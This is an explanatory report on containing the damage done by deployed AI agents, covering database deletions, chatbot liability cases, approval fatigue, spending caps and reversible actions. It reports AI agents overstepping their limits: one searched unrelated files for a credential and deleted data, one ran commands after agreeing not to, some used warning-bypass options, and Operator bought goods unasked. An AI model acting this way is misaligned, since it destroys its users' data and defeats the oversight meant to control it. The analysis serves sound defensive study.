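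The model put the wrong address in one field. Unlike the PocketOS agent, it hadn't searched for a credential, and the developer had asked it to work on the schema. It still should have avoided this mistake, since Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for both databases.

The agent could change production data freely, and nobody had to approve its commands. An approval step might not have helped much, because "diff" is a common name for commands that only compare things, and a reviewer unfamiliar with shadow databases could easily have approved this one. A read-only credential would have worked better, because Prisma could not have used it to wipe the tables.

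The developer used backups and copies held elsewhere to recover or rebuild most of the content, but the site needed unplanned reconstruction. The project was not critical to anyone, but a business with the same patchy backups might have lost customers' orders.

Prisma responded two days after the deletion. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such incidents "tool failures" rather than agent failures. Prisma wipes a shadow database without a confirmation prompt, and users of hosts such as Supabase often have to enter its address by hand, so an address entered in the wrong field can erase real data. Madden also points out that when a warning stops a command, the error message often names the option that bypasses the warning. An agent trying to make the command succeed may then use that option.

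The new version, Prisma 8, has no shadow database and plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the schema, without connecting to any database. Madden's article promotes this version, so Prisma has a commercial reason to criticize its older design, but the criticism is convincing because the dangerous behavior was documented and easy to trigger. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the production keys from connecting to the database directly.

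### Blaming the agent or the access

A human contractor who found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a client's disk would get most of the blame. It seems reasonable to hold the PocketOS agent, and the companies that built it, to a similar standard. Crane had done much of what these suppliers advise, including paying for a leading model and writing explicit safety rules, and Cursor advertised safeguards against destructive commands.

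The opposing view is that both incidents were ordinary failures of access control. A thief, a buggy script or a tired employee with the same token could have caused the same loss. Antipov blames the July deletion on both the way the developer had set up access and Claude's mistake. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and rejects the idea that the incident is about one bad agent.

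Adversa AI, a security vendor, examined nine cases over fourteen months in which coding agents destroyed data. It attributes perhaps half of them to users who had switched off safeguards. In another case, an agent acknowledged an instruction not to run anything and then ran more commands. Adversa AI also finds that the agents were usually attempting something sensible, such as clearing temporary files, and that the damage came from details like how the computer interpreted a file path. Nine cases are too few for a reliable percentage, but they are evidence against blaming users for every incident.

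Each deletion required both a wrong command and permission to carry it out. The main practical difference is that permissions are easier for the owner to verify. A developer can check in a few minutes whether a token can delete a test volume, but showing that a model will almost never send the wrong deletion request would take thousands of trial runs, for the reasons given in the section on testing. Access control is therefore the better place for an owner to start, even if the agent deserves much of the blame.

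However, calling the failure "ordinary" understates what agents change. A person who met a mismatched credential in staging would probably have asked a colleague rather than searched unrelated files for another key. An agent can search a whole project in seconds, so forgotten tokens that caused no trouble while only a few careful employees worked on the code become much more dangerous once an agent can read every file.

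### Reverting code and recovering data

Suppose an online shop with 40,000 customers lets an agent make two changes. The first accidentally lowers the shipping fee from $8 to $5. The second is a migration that removes the delivery address column, because the agent mistakes it for a copy of the billing address. Both go live at 10:00, and an employee notices them at 11:00.

| Stage | Wrong shipping fee | Removed address column |
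|---|---|---|
| What the repository stores | The old code and the new code | The command that removes the column, but no addresses |
| 10:00: the change goes live | New orders pay $5 for shipping | The database deletes 40,000 delivery addresses |
| 11:00: an employee reverts the change | The old code is back in the repository | The command is gone from the repository, but the addresses are still missing |
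| 11:10: the shop deploys the reverted code | New orders pay $8 again | The software looks for a column that no longer exists, so checkout may fail |
| Next repair | None needed | An engineer creates the column again, and it is empty |
| Recovery of the contents | None needed | The engineer loads the 2:00 backup into a separate database and copies the addresses across |
| What remains | 60 orders that underpaid by $3 each, or $180 | Addresses entered between 2:00 and 10:00, and any parcels sent to the wrong place |

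The repository can undo the first change because it contains everything that changed, but not the second, because the addresses were never in it. Many migration tools let a developer write a reverse migration, but reversing the removal of a column only adds back an empty one. A database can usually roll back a migration that fails partway, but not one that finishes and turns out to be wrong.

The engineer uses a separate database to avoid losing the orders placed since 2:00, but the repair can only restore what the backup contains. If 90 customers a day add or change an address, spread evenly over the day, about 30 addresses from those eight hours will be missing or out of date. With a backup as old as the one PocketOS first used, the number would be about 8,000.

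The shop could have removed the column in stages. It could have first deployed code that no longer used the column, waited a month to see whether anything broke, and then taken a fresh backup and deleted the column. Until the deletion, reverting the code would have undone the change completely. The added expense would have been little more than a month of unneeded storage.

Labels can help a reviewer spot the dangerous stage. Prisma 8 marks every operation in a migration as additive, widening, data or destructive, so the removal of a column stands out from harmless changes. But the label doesn't show whether anyone still needs the column. An operation that only changes data can also do lasting harm, for example by overwriting every customer's address with the same text.

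Reverting code is not always safe either. When Knight Capital's staff removed the new code, the fault spread to seven more servers. Reverting could also break the shop's checkout, because the old code depends on a column that the database no longer has.

### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

Individual incidents don't show how often agents cause damage. The best long-term evidence on ordinary code changes comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

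The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% were labeled as AI-written. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, declined slightly. It would have risen if the agents had been producing many broken changes.

The number of reverts can rise even when their share of pull requests stays steady or falls. He et al. estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's pull requests had grown by 80% and their reverts by 40%. The share of pull requests reverted would therefore have fallen by about a fifth.

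A revert is a sign that someone noticed a problem, traced it to a particular change and undid that change. Counting reverts works well for changes that visibly break the software soon after release. It misses faults that nobody has noticed and faults that developers repair with a new change instead of a revert. It also doesn't measure severity, so a misplaced button and a day-long outage count the same if each leads to a single revert.

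He and colleagues also checked for repairs. In the week after an AI-labeled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that these developers were busier in general rather than mainly fixing the AI's mistakes. The check is rough because the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files.

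After the target was set, AI-labeled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This figure measures how often AI-labeled changes undo other work, so it doesn't show that they were undone less often themselves. Developers may prefer to do their reverts by hand.

The share of pull requests with any human review also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports even less human scrutiny on the code-sharing site GitHub, where most AI-generated pull requests received no review. Less scrutiny can keep the number of reverts down by leaving faults undiscovered, but it can't hide a change that crashes the service. The flat revert share is therefore still decent evidence against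 a large increase in obviously broken code. He and colleagues interpret it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, at one company with unusually favorable conditions.

None of this measures the risk of deletion. The agents at PocketOS and in the July incident sent their commands directly to live systems, without a pull request that anyone could review or revert. If the same thing had happened at the company in the study, the revert figures might not have changed. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss incidents. A company could therefore have a low revert rate and still lose its database, so the study doesn't contradict the deletion stories.

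Lists of incidents have a different weakness, which is that whoever compiles them may benefit if the problem looks large. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* draws on 7,246 public reports and counts 344 verified cases of damage by agents at organizations between September 2023 and May 2026, including 188 that involved no outside attacker. Cyera sells a product for securing agents, so it has such an interest, although that doesn't make its cases false.

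The list can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many jobs agents did over the same period. If agents with access to live systems did a million jobs, 188 harmful ones would be about 1 in 5,300. If they did a billion, it would be about 1 in 5.3 million. The number of cases is also uncertain, because companies have good reasons to keep such accidents quiet, while a dramatic deletion may get more press than hundreds of successful migrations.

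Hosting companies are probably best placed to produce a real rate. Railway now lets customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletion requests customers reverse. It would also need to know which requests came from agents, but the PocketOS request looked to Railway like one from any other authorized program.

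## Making promises to customers

A customer-service agent can cost a company money without changing a record or making a payment, if it makes a promise in a chat that the law lets the customer enforce. A developer can often revert code without anyone's help, but a company's ability to take back a promise depends on what the customer has done since.

### From information to a completed refund

Four situations have different legal consequences, though they can follow one another in a single chat.

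| Situation | Example | What the company can still withdraw | What the customer may have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | "You can claim the discount after your trip" | The statement, by correcting it | Bought a ticket they would not otherwise have bought |
| Unauthorized offer | "Renew for a year and get $50" | The offer, usually until the customer accepts | Turned down a competitor's deal |
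| Accepted contract | The customer renews | Nothing, without the customer's agreement or a legal ground such as a known mistake | Given up the right to leave |
| Completed action | The agent pays the $50 | Nothing, though the company can ask for the money back | Spent it |

Common-law courts generally enforce a promise only if the customer gives something in return. An agent that writes "we'll add $50 for your trouble" has usually only offered a gift, which the company can withdraw before crediting the account. US courts, however, sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on to their detriment. If the $50 depends on the customer renewing or dropping a complaint, acceptance normally creates a contract, so a withdrawal has to reach the customer before they accept.

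An AI agent can do damage by giving customers wrong information, even if it makes them no offer. In April 2025, an AI support system for the coding tool Cursor told users that a subscription covered only one device. The company had no such rule, but some users announced that they were canceling before it corrected the statement.

### What Air Canada's chatbot got wrong

The best-known decision on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. Air Canada did offer these fares, but the chatbot wrongly said that someone who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that correctly said applications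 were not allowed after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week of the first purchase, but Air Canada refused.

An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still denied liability, arguing that Moffatt hadn't followed the correct procedure, that its contract terms protected it, and that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said the last argument in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another.

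The legal ground was *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. This difference could matter to a passenger who would have paid full price anyway, because the wrong information might not have cost them anything. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice for the full fare.

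The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The damages seem to be $20 too low, because it made two $10 errors when adding up the fares. Its itemized figures give $670.88.

Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may have used a language model or returned prewritten answers. The airline did not produce the contract terms it relied on either. In an email discussion among lawyers, Kelvin Low asked whether such terms would have survived scrutiny against a consumer, a question the tribunal never had to decide. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

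Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier cases about preprogrammed tools. That seems right, and it is why the tribunal's reasoning should carry over to language models. The tribunal asked who ran the website and whether the customer could reasonably trust it, and neither answer depends on how the software produced its text.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

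A company may have the technical ability to reverse a transaction but no right to do it. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a cryptocurrency exchange that had reversed transactions.

In April 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program had supplied most of Quoine's buy and sell orders, so orders gradually ran out. Six days later, Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price on offer. By then, the best remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether when it had too little market data. The normal price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin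 for Ether worth about 12 Bitcoin.

Quoine canceled the trades the next day. Its terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible", and the court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Quoine had also posted a notice that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that this notice was not part of the contract because Quoine hadn't done enough to draw users' attention to it.

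Quoine's main defense was mistake. The majority answered that both sides' programs had worked as designed. The two customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, but not about a term of the trades. Even if their mistake had counted, Quoine would have had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known of it. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output, so the court examined what its programmer knew from the time he wrote the code until the trades. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm, and had no plan to exploit anyone's error.

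The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades because any reasonable trader who saw them would have recognized a serious error. B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance's solution seems fairer in this case, since nobody else had yet relied on the trades, but the majority's rule makes it easier to know in advance which automated trades will stand.

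Neither opinion settles how to treat a language model. Its developer doesn't choose each output in advance, so there may be no answer to why the programmer set a certain price. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this problem. But it should arise less often in customer service than in trading. When a company's agent makes a mistaken offer to a person, the court has to determine what the customer knew, which is a familiar question. That question is harder if the customer also uses an agent.

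### Authority and known mistakes

In law, an agent is normally a person with power to bind someone else. An employee has *actual authority* to do what the employer has permitted. The employee has *apparent authority* if the employer's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the employee has permission. A policy against giving credits limits actual authority, but it doesn't limit apparent authority if customers can't know about it.

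An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a court is more likely to treat it as the company's tool than as its representative. Whether the customer could reasonably believe the promise still matters. An offer of a $50 credit from a retailer's own support chat is believable, but an offer of a free car isn't.

A customer who knows that an offer is a mistake generally can't hold the company to it. Under the Singapore court's version of this rule, a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price. If that side didn't know but should have, the court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), which the court relied on, buyers ordered more than 1,600 laser printers at S$66 each instead of S$3,854. They lost because they knew the price was wrong. Someone who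 talks a car dealer's chatbot into selling a new car for $1 would probably lose too. The rule is much less useful against a customer who accepts a $50 credit, because companies often give credits of that size.

### Statutes on automated contracts

US law has recognized contracts made by software for more than 25 years. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), an "electronic agent" and an individual can form a contract. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the uniform act. A company therefore can't avoid a contract just because no employee took part. But the act only provides that a contract may be formed this way, so a court still has to find an offer and an acceptance.

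The uniform act also helps people who make a mistake when dealing with a company's software. A customer who orders 1,000 items instead of 100 can cancel if the software gave no chance to correct the error, provided the customer reports it promptly, returns the goods and hasn't benefited from them. This rule covers only individuals' own errors, so a company whose agent made the mistake has to rely on its contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

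In 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission, known as UNCITRAL, adopted a model law for contracts that software makes or carries out. As UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide, the law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected result doesn't change this. An optional article prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions are met:

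- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

The $50 credit would probably fail the second condition. It might also fail the first, because a company that deploys a language model knows the model sometimes gets policies wrong.

A model law has legal force only in countries that enact it, but it can also influence private contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) cites the model law as background to its draft of standard terms for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them.

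### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court reached a different result from *Moffatt* in a case about a general-purpose chatbot. A user named Liang asked about university admissions, and the chatbot invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

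According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that the promise did not express the developer's intention and that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on it. The developer had prominently warned that answers might be inaccurate, and Liang had shown no actual loss. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* concludes that AI-generated statements don't constitute the provider's intent. That is too broad for a seller's own agent, since CTILS describes a finding based on the specific circumstances. Sixth Tone reports that the developer had not authorized the system to express intent on its behalf, whereas a shop that sets up an agent to offer refunds has given it almost exactly that authority.

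In the UK, a regulator can act even if no customer sues. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which covers agents that answer queries and process refunds. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that a business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA can enforce these rules directly, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). A company that advertises credits and then refuses to pay them could be breaking consumer law whether or not a contract exists, though the guidance doesn't turn every mistaken offer into a contract.

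### A $50 credit offered to 1,000 customers

Suppose a shop's agent offers a $50 store credit to customers who keep a late order instead of returning it. The shop's policy forbids credits for late delivery, but the agent makes the offer to 1,000 customers in one morning.

| When the shop notices | Customers | Value of credits | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer hasn't accepted | 600 | $30,000 | Withdraw the offer |
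| The customer has accepted but not spent the credit | 250 | $12,500 | Honor it, or risk breaking a contract |
| The customer has spent the credit | 150 | $7,500 | Accept the loss, or ask for the money |

Honoring every offer would cost up to $50,000. The real cost would be lower, because goods cost the shop less than their selling price and some customers never use their credits. Withdrawing the 600 open offers reduces the maximum to $20,000. If 60 of the affected customers complain and each complaint costs $8 in staff time, the withdrawal costs $480. The shop should also give everyone whose offer it withdraws more time to return their orders, since some may have missed the deadline while considering the offer.

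Canceling the 250 accepted credits would save at most $12,500. These customers gave up returning their goods in exchange for the credits, and few had any reason to suspect a mistake. The shop could offer them a new chance to return the goods if they agree to cancel, but it would be in a weak position if they refused.

Reversing the spent credits is worse still. Suppose 90 of the 150 customers repay when asked, so the shop recovers $4,500. Contacting all 150 at $10 each costs $1,500. If 20 of them stop shopping there, and each would have brought in $100 of profit, the shop loses another $2,000 and ends up only $1,000 better off. If 30 leave, it gains nothing. The shop may also have no right to the money. The Singapore court held in *Quoine* that B2C2 had not been unjustly enriched, because it received the Bitcoin under valid contracts. Even without a contract, a customer who spent the credit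 in good faith may have a defense.

The shop therefore does best by withdrawing the open offers quickly and honoring the rest. Its loss depends mostly on how soon it notices the problem. If an employee had noticed after ten offers, the shop could have honored all of them for $500.

### Why repeated errors are more dangerous

An employee who misunderstands the credit policy might mislead a few dozen customers a day. An agent with the same misunderstanding can mislead everyone who asks, because every conversation uses the same model, instructions and policy documents. An error in a training manual can have a similar effect on employees, but some of them will probably question it.

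Suppose each of 1,000 conversations has a 1% chance of producing the forbidden offer, and each offer costs $50. The expected loss is $500 however the errors are related. The *standard deviation*, a measure of how far the loss typically falls from that average, is

σ = L × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here L is the loss per error, n is the number of conversations, p is the chance of an error in each, and ρ is the correlation between errors in any two conversations. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and σ is about $157, so the shop will almost never lose more than $1,000. If one shared fault causes all the errors, ρ is 1 and σ is about $4,975. The shop then has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $50,000. Even if ρ is only 0.1, σ is about $1,580, ten times the figure for independent errors.

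An average error rate from testing doesn't show whether mistakes will be spread out or happen all at once. A company with many customers can normally treat small mistakes as a predictable expense, but not if they all happen on the same morning. Customers can make this worse by sharing screenshots of a credit the agent wrongly promised, which leads more people to ask for it.

### Disclaimers, fixed wording and handover to staff

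A general warning that answers may be wrong probably protects a seller less than it protected the Chinese developer. Air Canada lost even though its chatbot linked to the correct rule. Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes the CMA's advice that businesses should consider labeling the agent as AI so that customers don't think they are dealing with a person. The business remains responsible for what the agent tells them.

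General warnings also make the service less useful. If a fifth of 1,000 customers phone to confirm what the agent told them, at $6 a call, the shop spends $1,200 repeating the agent's answers. A narrower notice, such as "Credits are final only once they appear in your account", gives customers something they can check. The notice should appear next to the offer, since Quoine lost partly because it hadn't properly notified users of its cancellation rule. A court might still refuse to apply the notice to a consumer who had already given up a return.

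Fixed wording prevents more errors. The agent picks from approved sentences, and ordinary software fills in the amount from the customer's account. The agent can't invent a credit this way, though it can still choose the wrong sentence. A mistake in an approved sentence will reach every customer who gets it, and Air Canada's misleading answer may have been a mistake of this kind. A customer with an unusual problem may also get a reply that doesn't address it. A reasonable compromise is to use fixed wording for prices, deadlines and refunds, and let the agent write the rest.

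Handing offers to an employee gives the company a chance to stop a mistake before the customer sees it, but customers have to wait, perhaps overnight. It is also expensive. If checking each reply takes $4 of an employee's time, checking all 1,000 replies costs $4,000, eight times the expected loss.

Checking only the first 20 replies after each change to the agent's instructions would cost $80. If the change has made every reply wrong, the first check will reveal it. If it has made one in ten wrong, the 20 checks have an 88% chance of catching at least one wrong reply. They would miss most rare, isolated mistakes, but the shop can afford to honor those.

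## Setting limits, approvals and ways to undo

Besides checking an agent's replies before customers see them, a deployer can contain its mistakes by removing a power from it, capping that power, delaying its effect, or preparing to reverse what the agent does. The table lists the choices in the order a deployer should consider them, since the earlier ones depend less on anyone noticing a mistake in time.

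| Choice | What it reduces | What it may increase | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the power | Misexecution and irreversible commitments that need it | Non-delivery, if the job needs it too | Staff do that step |
| Cap it | The size of both | Non-delivery, when the agent reaches the cap | Handling exceptions |
| Delay its effect | Irreversible commitments | Late delivery | Waiting, and someone to look meanwhile |
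| Ask a person | Misexecution and irreversible commitments, if the person reads | Non-delivery, if nobody answers | Staff time |
| Prepare to reverse it | Irreversible commitments | Misexecution, if the reversal goes wrong | Backups, cancellation fees and engineering |

### Removing and capping powers

The wealth manager Arca uses agents for client work that can last ten days, such as planning how to fund a tax bill. According to Neely (2026), in *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)*, the agents can't move money, sell assets or write to clients. A person reviews each finished plan and carries it out. Neely cautions that these are the company's own claims. The design's clear advantage is that software enforces the restrictions, so they hold even when the adviser is tired.

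The drawback of withholding a payment tool is that the agent can't pay an urgent invoice at midnight. Agents also often attempt jobs they lack the tools for, so the deployer should tell the agent which steps a person will do.

If the job needs the power, the deployer can cap it. Hsu and colleagues list caps on the value, volume and velocity of transactions, and a payment agent may need more than one of them. A limit of $500 per payment would stop a misplaced decimal point, but an agent stuck in a loop could still send 40 payments of $450, or $18,000. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop it after the fourth. The most the firm can lose before it notices is then

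Maximum loss = daily limit × days between checks

That is $2,000 if someone checks the account every day and $14,000 if someone checks it once a week.

A cap on an agent's running costs can cause non-delivery. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, point out that an agent can spend its whole budget without exceeding it and still produce nothing usable. In their system, once an agent has spent a significant share of its budget without saving any work, it may only take actions that lead to a draft, a checkpoint or a partial result. In their evaluation, no run used up its budget without leaving some work behind. The system intervened in 94.8% of policy violations, and agents still completed 86.9% of tasks. About one violation in 20 went ahead without intervention, a rate that may be tolerable for reading a document but not for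 sending a wire transfer.

### Delaying the effect

Delaying an action gives people time to notice a mistake and cancel the action before it takes effect. Suppose a firm notices 30% of its misdirected payments within four hours and 80% within a day, and can't recover any of them once the money leaves. For a $5,000 payment to the wrong account, a four-hour hold reduces the average loss from $5,000 to $3,500, and a one-day hold reduces it to $1,000.

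The hold also delays every correct payment by a day. A firm can delay fewer payments by holding only the first payment to each new account, where a wrong account number is most likely. It should exempt payments with a deadline, such as payroll, and have someone check those before they go out.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip, without asking him. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked for confirmation first.

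This was misexecution, because the agent made a purchase when Fowler had asked for a search. OpenAI had trained the model to request confirmation before important actions, and had reported that the model did so in 92% of the test cases where it should have. A confirmation that depends on the model can fail like any other model output. The payment step can itself require approval, as OpenAI's later ChatGPT Wallet does, so that the purchase fails if the model doesn't ask.

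The deployer also has to put the approval step in the right place. *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes agent-building tools from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google for relying on developers to do this correctly. The paper proposes an alternative design, but its criticism applies to any system where one route to the payment service requires approval and another doesn't.

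### Why approvers stop reading

Suppose an agent proposes 200 payments a day and 1% are wrong. A reviewer who checks each one for 90 seconds will spend five hours to find two errors. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time and finish in minutes. Every check takes effort, but few checks catch an error, and the reviewer often doesn't see the benefit when one does. A more accurate agent makes it more tempting to approve payments unread, because the reviewer sees even fewer errors.

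In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Hsu and colleagues cite her paper and later experiments to argue that people who monitor a competent system become slow, disengaged and prone to approving by reflex.

They propose looking for this in the approval records. Each type of evidence can mislead, though some more than others.

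| Evidence | Sign of reflexive approval | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | Most approvals take two or three seconds | The proposals are very simple |
| Edits | The reviewer never changes anything | The agent's drafts are good |
| Rejections | The reviewer hasn't rejected anything for months | The agent hasn't made a mistake |
| Planted errors | The reviewer approves most of them | The errors were unusually hard to spot |

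Planting errors is the best way to measure how often reviewers catch them, because the tester knows the right answer. The firm occasionally inserts a wrong proposal, such as a payment to an outdated account, and the software blocks it even if the reviewer approves it. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer catches 12 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 30%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between 18% and 45%.

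Hsu and colleagues don't yet know what thresholds to use, or whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. They also want labor protections so that employers don't use the results to punish people. These protections seem necessary for accuracy as well as fairness, since employees who fear the test may tell each other what the planted errors look like.

The usual remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Suppose 200 daily payments contain two errors, and a reviewer who checks them all catches 30%, or 0.6 errors a day. If the firm sends the reviewer only the 20 riskiest payments, such as those to new accounts, these might contain 1.5 of the errors. With time to read each payment properly, the reviewer might catch 90% of those, or 1.35 errors a day, in half an hour. This works only if the firm can identify the risky payments, and it leaves the other 180 unreviewed.

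The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports a recommendation that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. JPMorganChase's planned controls for agents include escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions.

Even a careful approver may have little choice. Neely argues that when an adviser receives a finished plan, the agent has already shaped the decision by selecting the evidence and ranking the options. The adviser can't consider an option that the agent left out. Neely also worries that junior staff will never learn to recognize a bad plan if agents do all the background analysis. One partial remedy is to have an employee occasionally prepare a plan without the agent and compare it with the agent's plan.

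### What a signed mandate proves

An approval usually leaves a record in one company's database, which other companies have no particular reason to trust. A *signed mandate* is a record of the user's terms that others can check. The user's device signs the terms with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Changing even one digit of the terms makes the signature invalid.

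In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which uses such mandates. Users who are present sign the final shopping cart, while those who will be away sign an instruction in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google and introduced in 2026, links the shopper's identity and instructions to the resulting transaction. A draft standard hosted by the internet standards body IETF (2026) covers agents more generally and requires every authorization to state what the agent is to do, what limits apply and how long the permission lasts.

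Suppose a user signs a mandate for a black printer cartridge costing at most $40, and the agent buys a $35 black cartridge that doesn't fit the printer. The purchase meets every signed term, so the mandate proves that the user authorized it. That proof may make the purchase harder to dispute, but it doesn't show that the agent bought the right thing. If the mandate had included the printer's model number, the shop's software could have rejected the order. A signature also can't show that the user read the cart before signing.

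Mandates therefore reduce misexecution only when someone checks the purchase against the mandate's terms before payment. Otherwise they mainly help to settle disputes afterwards.

### Three ways to prepare an undo

Engineers have three common ways to make an agent's work reversible:

- A *snapshot* is a copy of a system's earlier state. It works well for files and databases the deployer controls, apart from the loss of later changes.
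- With a *delayed commit*, the agent prepares a set of changes where they have no outside effect, and the system then applies all of them or none. This prevents half-finished work, provided that one system controls every change.
- A *compensating action* is a new step that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund after a charge. It is often the only choice when several companies are involved, since no customer can restore an airline's database.

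In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a sequence of steps with matching compensations, which they called a *saga*. Researchers have since applied similar ideas to AI agents. STRATUS, which a team from the University of Illinois and IBM published in 2025, repairs faults in cloud services. If its commands leave a service in a worse state, it undoes them before trying something else. On two sets of test problems, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. That figure compares whole systems, so the undo feature may account for only part of the difference. Undoing actions is also unusually easy in cloud software, because the agent can reverse many of its commands without anyone else's consent.

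### A trip whose third step fails

Suppose an agent is arranging a conference trip. It books a flight for $420 and then a hotel for $360, but the conference sells out before it can buy the $250 ticket, so it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

| Step | Result | Compensation | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight | Booked for $420 | The airline charges $75 and gives a $345 travel credit | $75, and the use of $345 in cash |
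| 2. Hotel | Booked for $360 | The hotel refunds $240 | One night's charge, $120 |
| 3. Ticket | Sold out | None needed | The chance to attend |

Every cancellation succeeds, but the user has lost $195 and holds a credit they may never use. The airline and the hotel also have the traveler's personal details, and if a ticket for the same flight becomes available next week, it may cost more.

An agent that found the problem the same day could often get the full $420 back. US airlines generally have to offer either free cancellation or a free hold for 24 hours when a customer books directly at least a week before departure.

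Booking in a better order would help more. If the conference has a 10% chance of selling out, booking it last has an expected cancellation cost of 10% of $195, or $19.50. Suppose instead that the ticket is non-refundable and the agent buys it first, with a 1% chance that the flight or hotel booking then fails. The expected cost is at most 1% of $325, or $3.25. The agent should generally start with the step most likely to fail and leave the steps hardest to reverse until last. When these rules conflict, as they do for a non-refundable ticket that may sell out, it can compare the expected costs.

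Compensation can fail too. If the hotel's website times out during the cancellation, the agent has to find out whether the booking still exists. It should record each completed step before starting the next, so that another program can finish the cancellations if the agent crashes. The cancellations should also be idempotent, so that repeating one doesn't issue a second refund.

### A proof for every tool call

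Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a stricter way to keep an agent within agreed terms. The parties write their agreement in a formal language that a computer can check. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call can't break the agreement. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is valid. Proofs can be hard to find but are easy to check, so the design leaves finding them to the untrusted agent.

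In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three constraints:

- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
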